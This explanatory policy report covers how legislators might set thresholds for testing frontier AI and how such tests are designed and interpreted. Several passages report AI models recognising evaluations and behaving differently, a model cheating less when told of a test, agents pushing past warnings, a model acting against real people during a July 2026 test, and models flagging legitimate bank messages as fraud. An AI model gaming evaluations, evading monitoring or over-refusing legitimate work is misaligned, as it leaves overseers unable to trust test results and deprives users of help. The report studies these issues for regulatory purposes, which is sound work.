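Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply. It is easy to check because accountants already audit it, but it has little to do with danger. A revenue threshold alone would also cover companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarkets, so legislators combine it with compute. California, New York and Illinois set the revenue threshold at $500 million a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this figure defines only "large" frontier developers. A smaller company with a model over 10^26 FLOP is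 exempt from the heavier duties but must still meet some others, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Under the Great American AI Act, a company with revenue below $50 million would not count as a frontier developer at all.

The revenue floor spares start-ups the paperwork, but it would also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet. California uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that earns its first $2 billion this year doesn't count as a large developer until January.

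Some bills have used the cost of training to decide which models must be tested. SB 1047 and an early version of New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at $100 million. Cost is harder to check than revenue, because a company that owns its chips can dispute what an hour on them is worth. It can also be hard to decide which spending counts toward a model's cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS notes that all the computing that led to it seems to have cost much more.

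Michigan's H.B. 4668, a bill still at an early stage when CSIS reviewed it, would cover a model only if its developer had spent over $5 million on computing for that model and over $100 million on all its models in the past 12 months. New York's legislators tried to cover models like R1 by adding a $5 million threshold for distilled models, but later dropped it. CSIS observes that this threshold would have missed a small, powerful model made by another technique.

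### Intended use and designation

A use trigger covers systems intended for particular jobs, as New York City's audit law does for hiring tools. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he faulted the bill for ignoring differences in how systems are used. Officials can check intended use from contracts and advertising, but only the customer knows the actual use. The trigger suits finished products. However, it would cover even a trivial program that sorts job applications by date, and it would miss a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses to plan a cyberattack, since no developer lists that as an intended use.

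Designation lets an authority name the models it considers dangerous. The European AI Office can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the top tier, and the 2026 American order leaves the choice to the National Security Agency, which uses a classified benchmark. An authority with this power can reach a small model that falls below every numerical threshold. But it can also choose badly, or under political pressure, and developers can't predict the result from the text of the law. The authority also has to know that a model exists. Unless developers must give notice of smaller models, officials may first hear of one on the day of its release, too late to require testing beforehand.

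### Four developers under five regimes

The four developers below are invented. Each pays $1 million per 10^24 FLOP of computing. The start-up trained its general-purpose model wastefully, and the model can do nothing dangerous. The last firm took the open-weight developer's model and trained it further to break into computer networks.

| | Large laboratory | Start-up | Open-weight developer | Fine-tuning firm |
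|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 10^23, on top of the original 9 × 10^25 |
| Cost of this model | $300m | $120m | $90m | $100,000 |
| Cost of all its models this year | $1bn | $120m | $150m | $100,000 |
| Revenue last year | $10bn | $20m | $700m | $30m |
| Is the model dangerous? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The next table shows which duties each developer would have. "Over-reach" marks a harmless model that the regime covers, and "gap" marks a dangerous one that it leaves out.

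| Regime | Large laboratory | Start-up | Open-weight developer | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties | Full duties: **over-reach** | Full duties | Light transparency duties: **gap**, unless designated |
| California, New York and Illinois | Full duties | Some duties: **mild over-reach** | None: **gap** | None: **gap** |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Full duties | None | None: **gap** | None: **gap** |
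| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Full duties | Full duties: **over-reach** | None: **gap** | None: **gap** |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending) | Full duties | Full duties: **over-reach** | Full duties | None: **gap** |

All five regimes handle the large laboratory correctly, but none fully covers the fine-tuning firm. The EU and Michigan regimes cover the open-weight developer, but they also impose full duties on the start-up. The federal draft correctly exempts the start-up, but only by luck, because the exemption is based on revenue. With revenue of $20 million, the start-up would be exempt even if its model were dangerous.

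The open-weight developer is the most worrying of these cases because it can't recall its model after release. Its revenue exceeds the state laws' minimum for a large developer, but it has no duties under them because its training run stopped, perhaps deliberately, 10% short of the threshold.

### Measuring capability, and the perplexity proposal

If officials want to decide which models to cover by what they can do, someone has to measure every candidate, and the test has to be cheap enough to run on models that turn out to be harmless. Standard benchmarks are cheap but become outdated quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies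 have stopped reporting the results. A threshold of 85% would have singled out the best models of 2023 but could not separate ordinary models from exceptional ones in 2025.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't run out in this way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a passage the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

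loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time.

Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. They meant these limits to pace development, but a legislature could also use them to decide which models need a full test.

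Perplexity has one advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way for a model to learn more from the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls while its compute total stays the same. Perplexity can also show sudden change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

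Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but he saw three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The most serious for a testing rule is that loss measures the model after pretraining and ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技 gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's own composite measure:

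| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also noticed that the company's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If a legislature had set a perplexity threshold just beyond GPT-4, the rule could have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

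Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game. A developer can change its training so that the loss figure gets worse while the model stays just as strong, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, he objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's objection is weaker against a testing trigger, because a developer that crosses the line has to run a test but can keep training.

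Comparing companies is difficult too, as Mowshowitz points out, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If the first model's software divides the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.8 and its perplexity is about 2.2. If the second model's software divides it into 200, its loss is 1.0 and its perplexity is about 2.7. A regulator could correct for this by dividing each total by the number of characters instead of tokens. It would also need a test passage that no developer had trained on. OpenAI tested on its own private code, which competitors can't use to check their models.

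Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast a testing threshold based on perplexity would go out of date. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, if a legislature set the threshold at today's frontier, then in two years developers could release models that are exempt from testing but about as capable as next year's frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

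Kaplan wants developers to track three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A testing rule could use overall capability directly, because it is measured after reinforcement learning has had its effect. But a small model that is expert in virology and poor at everything else would get a low overall score, so a screening test should include a few questions on each danger the law names.

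A developer can use a model internally for months to build its successor, and a testing requirement that begins at release would not apply during that time. The Great American AI Act would address part of this gap by setting up confidential reporting of catastrophic risks from large developers' internal use of their models.

### Who may change the line

Compute thresholds may need to rise or fall. CSIS suggests that legislators might raise the threshold to 10^27 FLOP if models trained with 10^26 FLOP go for months without serious incidents. If smaller models reach the same abilities, legislators may want to lower the threshold or find another way to cover them.

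The European AI Office can bring a single model under the rules without changing the general threshold. Under a draft of California's SB 53, the Attorney General would have reported to the Legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators would have had to pass another law to cover those developers. The final act dropped this provision and kept only the technology department's recommendations. New York's law authorizes officials to make rules.

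Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI's director would recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the Secretary of Commerce could make rules to carry out the act, including criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial". Those criteria would greatly affect which models are covered, since developers modify their models constantly. Neither power clearly extends to the 10^26 figure, so changing it might require Congress to act.

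An agency can respond within months, while a legislature may take years. But developers have reason to fear an agency that can extend its own reach without limit. A drafter can give the agency the power and restrict how it is used, as in this invented clause:

> Before releasing a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a developer must run CAISI's screening test. If the model scores above CAISI's cutoff, it must undergo the full test. CAISI may designate any other model, including a modified one, if it publishes its reasons. CAISI may change the compute threshold and the cutoff score once a year, after 60 days of public comment.

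Here, compute determines only which developers must take the cheap screening test. If that test works, the large laboratory and the open-weight developer would go on to the full test. The start-up would pay only for the screening. The fine-tuning firm would still escape testing unless CAISI heard of its model in time to designate it. CAISI could narrow that gap by trying similar fine-tuning on the open-weight model before the model is released, at a cost of about $100,000 in this example.

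## Designing the tests and calculating what they can show

Testers still have to design the screening test and the full test in that clause, and both involve the same steps. They name the harm, describe how it could happen and choose tasks that represent the hard parts. They then get the model to perform as well as it can, compare its performance with that of people or earlier models, test the safeguards separately and report how uncertain the results are. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, had eight days to do most of this with two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

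### From a named harm to a set of tasks

"Biological risk" is too broad to test. Testers need a description that specifies an act and an actor, such as "helping a person with no laboratory training to produce a dangerous virus", to know what would count as evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation (ALLAI, 2025).

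The result can depend on which actor the test assumes, so the same model might pass a test about novices and fail one about experts. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail. Such answers are probably of limited use to a novice but could still help an experienced scientist plan.

A legislature could specify a property of the model instead of a harm, but that is riskier. Boddy and Joseph want regulators to cap an agent's "agency", meaning how rigidly it holds preferences, how far it works without supervision and how persistently it pursues goals. They would measure these properties from the model's internal activity, but acknowledge that the method still needs validation. Nobody knows what measured level precedes an accident, so any statutory cap would be a guess.

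Next, the testers write down the steps that could lead to the harm. Developers that sign the EU Code have to do this for each risk they identify. SecureBio's ABC-Bench test covers some of these steps for a biological risk, including designing viral DNA, getting it past DNA suppliers' checks, and assembling it.

Experts disagree about which steps are hard. Many people are reassured by the hands-on skill that biology requires, but Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a test of rare expertise examines the wrong step. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) call for benchmarks built around the key elements of success, and they believe models can already guide a motivated user through them. A detailed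 description of a path to misuse is also a set of instructions, so a law should require developers to write one without requiring them to publish it.

Written questions are the cheapest tasks. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 of them, mostly about troubleshooting experiments. Such tests become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer reveal anything about new models, although a set of difficult ones still distinguishes between them.

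The form of a question also affects the score. RAND researchers asked seven AI agents to name the right software tool for a biological task, and many answered correctly about 80% of the time. When the researchers put the same question inside a realistic workflow, every agent became less accurate, according to the newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026). Benchmarks made from the figures in scientific papers may also miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are common in laboratory work, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks using raw experimental data.

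### Getting a fair measurement

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try very hard. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation.

Refusals are the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about human pathogens. A tester who marked those refusals as wrong answers would have given a knowledgeable model a score near zero. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends letting testers use versions that don't refuse. SecureBio had only part of this access when it tested GPT-5.5. The biological content filter was off, but the model itself still refused most tasks in one protein-design set so often that SecureBio could conclude little from them.

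Other obstacles are mundane. GPT-5.5 sometimes lost marks for submitting code with the wrong indentation, which a determined user would fix in seconds. UK AISI's checklist for testers covers gross failures of this sort, whether the model has the right tools, and whether testers have used the full range of prompting techniques. UK AISI treats the norms for the more creative parts of elicitation as still evolving.

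Elicitation could always continue, since another month of work might bring out a little more capability. A law that demands a model's "full capability" therefore sets a standard nobody can meet, and lets a cautious tester keep going indefinitely. The EU Code sets a better stopping point. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Testers need to retrain the model if the developer will publish its weights, but not if the threat is a novice using a website. Even thorough elicitation may not overcome evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises the test and behaves differently.

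A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it, though experts often answered only some of the questions. Comparing a model with experts shows how much it knows. To find out how much it helps people, testers have to compare people who use it with people who have only the internet. Comparing a model with its predecessor is the least expensive option, but if a rule lets each model exceed the last by 10%, capability can nearly double after seven releases.

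Safeguards need their own test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, leaves safeguard testing out of its guide to evaluations. SecureBio's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 meant little because it mixed testing the model with testing its safeguards. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts, but GPT-5.4's figure included filters that were off for GPT-5.5.

Counting refusals can mislead too. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at the task of getting DNA past suppliers' checks, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer, so a safeguard test should grade what the user receives.

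A test should also include harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything will get full marks. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, tested six commercial models on 150 messages of the kind Nigerian bank customers receive, 66 of them legitimate. Several models labelled most of the legitimate messages suspicious or fraudulent, which a test containing only scams would not have revealed.

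The last step is to report uncertainty. SecureBio gave the virology score as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. A margin that narrow can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. A different set of 322 equally hard questions could move the score by as much as five points, and neither margin accounts for uncertainty about whether good answers lead to success in a laboratory. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offer statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

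### What belongs in the law

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent testing practices are "only beginning to emerge". A legislature can still settle much at each step, provided it leaves the details that will soon go out of date to an agency.

| Step | What a law can fix | What to leave to guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | The harms that count, and whether the actor is a novice or an expert | Worked examples |
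| Describe the path | A duty to write it down and show it to the regulator | The steps, some of them confidential |
| Choose tasks | At least one task for every hard step, and a yearly check that tasks still separate models | The tasks themselves |
| Elicit | Testing without refusals, with suitable tools, and a record of the time and money spent | Prompts, software and training methods |
| Compare | The comparison group, such as people with the internet but no AI | Recruitment and sample size |
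| Test safeguards | A separate result for the product that users will get | Methods of attack |
| Report uncertainty | A margin of error for every score, and who bears the doubt | The statistical model |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more flexible. It will often require developers to use methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That wording won't go out of date, but a developer and a regulator can disagree about what the state of the art was when a model was released. An agency could prevent most of these disputes by publishing a list of accepted methods each year and treating any developer that follows it as compliant.

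Guidance can also be too flexible. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, reported that in August 2026 NIST circulated a draft framework that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. That suits a hospital buying one product, but a regulator comparing five frontier models needs all five developers to run some of the same tests.

### A trial with 153 novices

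None of the written tests can show whether a beginner could act on a model's answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models.

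The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants got objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to ask for. They had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA.

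The main outcome was completing the middle three tasks, which together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that AI had no effect, because the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

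The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The AI group also did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

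The trial is weak evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models may have caused much of what had looked like clumsiness at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect, though its size can't be calculated from the 2025 data.

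The trial also does not show that novices could carry out the whole project, with or without AI. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants do the parts separately.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for tasks done on computers, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Relying on this result would alarm a regulator, while relying on the laboratory trial would probably reassure it. Test designers therefore have to identify the path to harm before they choose the tasks.

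Laboratory trials can't accompany every release. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run at each release. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a trial's results are bad, so it doesn't work for models with published weights.

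The sample rule doesn't say how much help counts as "substantially helps," and the choice of that number also decides whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer. If the rule clears any model whose trial finds no statistically significant help, small trials become the easiest way to pass. About 64% of the time, a trial as weak as this one would clear a model that doubled novices' odds. The law could instead require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below a limit. An upper end of 2.62 would pass a limit of three and fail a limit of two. Developers would then have a reason to run larger trials, but a harmless model could fail because its trial was too small. Getting the upper end below two would take about 500 participants, even if both groups had the same 6% success rate.

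### What a clean record proves

Safeguard tests often count failures, such as harmful answers the model should have refused to give. Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

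p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from the formula (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance that a system with failure rate p passes every test. The chance of catching a rare fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the fault's rate per test.

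| Runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3% |
| 300 | about 1% | 26% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 95% |

A tester who makes 300 attempts will miss a 1-in-1,000 fault about three times out of four. SecureBio ran most tasks ten times, which is plenty for an average score. But if a model refuses a request ten times out of ten, it could still comply about a quarter of the time. Even after 3,000 runs without a failure, a model could still fail on 1,000 in a million similar requests. A law that requires "no failures in testing" sets almost no standard unless it also specifies the number of runs.

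In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, a company would have to drive its cars about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

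Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can run thousands of prompts overnight. It is harder to know whether those prompts resemble what users will send.

### Attackers don't choose at random

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws each run at random from the situations the model will meet and that the runs are independent, but adversarial use violates both assumptions.

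A strange phrase might make a model drop its safeguards every time, yet appear in only one in a billion random prompts. A test of 3,000 random prompts would almost certainly miss it. An attacker could still find it by trying prompts, studying the refusals and adjusting, and could then use it every day and post it online. The failure rate could be one in a billion for ordinary users but 100% for an attacker who has the phrase.

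Repetition helps an attacker when the fault is random. If a safeguard fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker needs the same number, but may have all year to make them.

Runs are not independent when a tester repeats the same prompts. A tester who runs ten prompts 300 times each has 3,000 runs but only ten prompts. If no run breaks the model, the tester has learned a lot about those ten. But even if the tester picked them at random, the share of other prompts that would break the model could still be as high as 26%.

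Red-team results therefore need to be reported differently, by stating who attacked, for how long, with what access and what they found. If people chose the attempts in order to break the model, "no failures in 3,000 attempts" should not be reported as "a failure rate below 0.1%". SecureBio's three experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5 and found that harmless-sounding framings could weaken some refusals. They had not tried systematically to break the safeguards, and said they didn't know how well these would withstand a highly motivated user. A law can set a minimum effort, such as 200 hours by people with relevant expertise, but meeting that minimum would not give a probability of failure.

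### How a pass mark becomes restrictive

Suppose that 5 in 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe, so the test flags 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. If every flag stops a release, about two thirds of the 140 stopped releases are of safe models.

This happens because there are 19 safe models for every dangerous one, so even a small error rate among the safe models produces more false flags than correct ones. A British government algorithm had a similar problem. According to Uduimoh and colleagues, it wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims as high risk over three years. Two thirds of all the claims it flagged were legitimate, and the unnecessary checks cost about £4.4 million.

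The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on which models the law covers. If it covers only the most capable models, and 300 in every 1,000 of those are dangerous, the same test flags 270 dangerous models and 70 safe ones, so only about a fifth of its flags are false alarms.

The drafter can also move the pass mark, the highest danger score at which a model still passes. The middle row below shows the original test. The other two rows show the same test with different pass marks, using invented but plausible error rates.

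| Pass mark | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | False alarms per 1,000 models | False passes per 1,000 models | Share of flagged models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (low) | 98% | 30% | 285 | 1 | 85% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 95 | 5 | 68% |
| Lenient (high) | 70% | 2% | 19 | 15 | 35% |

Moving from the lenient mark to the middle one prevents ten false passes and adds 76 false alarms, or about eight for each false pass prevented. Moving from the middle mark to the strict one prevents four more false passes and adds 190 false alarms, or about 48 for each. A legislature should therefore choose the middle mark if it thinks releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding up a safe one, and the strict mark if it thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad. It has to make that judgement itself, because testing cannot determine how much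 worse one error is than the other.

How strict the mark should be depends on what happens to a flagged model. A strict mark makes sense if a flag only means two more weeks of testing, because a false alarm then does little harm. If flagged models are banned, the same mark would keep 285 acceptable models off the market in order to block 49 dangerous ones.

Testing in two stages works better than testing in one. Suppose every model takes a cheap screening test with the error rates in the strict row, and only the 334 it flags take a full test with the error rates in the middle row. The full test then flags about 44 dangerous models and 29 safe ones. False alarms fall to 29, from 95 if all 1,000 models took the full test, while false passes rise only from five to six. This gain depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If both use the same kind of written question, a safe model that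 fails the first will probably fail the second.

Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, testers need a better test. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and deeper access would help testers repeat tests and investigate odd results.

All these figures depend on how often the test is wrong, which nobody knows at present. If 5% of the 18 or so models in CSIS's count were dangerous, that would be about one model, far too few to measure a catch rate. A regulator could create its own dangerous cases by training ordinary models in hazardous skills inside a secure facility, then check whether the test flags them. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the test would have to flag 29 such models in a row before the regulator could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of models like them.

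## When test results mislead and when testing causes harm

A regulator could plant dangerous models among ordinary ones to measure how often its test misses them, but this would not show why it misses them. Different causes need different remedies, and some remedies create new problems. For example, to avoid underestimating a model, testers switch off its safeguards and give it the tools an attacker would have. These steps can make an acceptable product look dangerous, and in July 2026 they also let a model act against real people during a test.

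### How a dangerous model passes

One cause of misleading results is weak elicitation. A regulator can check for it fairly cheaply by giving a second team the first team's notes and a fixed budget, say two weeks. If the second team's score is much higher, the first team stopped too soon. If the scores match, that is some reassurance, though both teams may have missed the same technique.

Leaked test questions are harder to spot. They get into training data when someone posts them online and a developer later collects the page along with millions of others. In a capability test, memorised answers raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. In a safeguard test, leaks make the model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse the exact requests on the list while still answering similar ones. If it refuses 99% of the published requests but only 80% of newly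 written ones, a tester who uses only the published list will understate the failure rate by a factor of 20.

Even a sound result can go out of date soon after release because customers connect the model to new tools, new kinds of user arrive, and developers or outsiders train it further. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document.

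### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, which has become common, can also produce a false pass. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the evaluation awareness the institute has seen in pre-release testing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reported that Neo Research had found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

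A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. But if suspicion changes its behaviour, the runs in which it suspects a test are not good evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and sees no misconduct, but the model suspects a test in all but 40 runs. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 0.3% if every run counts, but the bound rises to about 7% if only those 40 do.

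In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling a model about a test changes its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, cheated far less when told about the test, while its predecessor hardly changed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that merely telling an agent about an evaluation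 made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose, correctly or not, made a large one.

A regulator therefore can't correct every score by a standard amount. It can make developers report how often a model recognised each test as a test and how its behaviour changed when it did, because the recognition rate is hard to use without knowing its effect on behaviour.

### How an acceptable model fails

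Hsu and Arnesen also found evidence of false alarms. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and all six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real use.

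Comparing test results with real use can expose this kind of false alarm, but a new model has no such record, so the developer would have to rely on a limited trial or on the previous model's record.

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off causes a false alarm only if the regulator takes the result to describe the finished product. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the same result is a fair warning. Easy tasks can also cause a false alarm, as the contrast between the computer-based and laboratory biology studies suggests.

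| Error | Cause | Sign that it has happened | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | Weak elicitation | A second team gets a much higher score with little extra work | A second team for borderline results, and a record of effort |
| False pass | Leaked test material | The model does better on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | Secret questions that the tester replaces every year |
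| False pass | Evaluation awareness | The model often mentions tests, or behaves worse in real use | A report on how often it recognised the test and what changed |
| False pass | Changes after release | The version in use has tools, users or training that the tested version lacked | A retest after listed changes, and routine checks on safeguards |
| False alarm | Safeguards off | The danger disappears when testers repeat the run on the finished product | Separate results with and without safeguards |
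| False alarm | Artificial scenario | The model behaves better in comparable real use | A comparison with real use, or a more realistic retest |
| False alarm | Tasks too easy | The model scores well, but people using it still can't do the whole job | A harder test to confirm the result |

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, depended on many such results. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report.

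Anthropic's main argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that it didn't know about, and that affected a model's behaviour everywhere, was very unlikely. Anthropic based this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, its knowledge of how it had trained these models, and its alignment tests.
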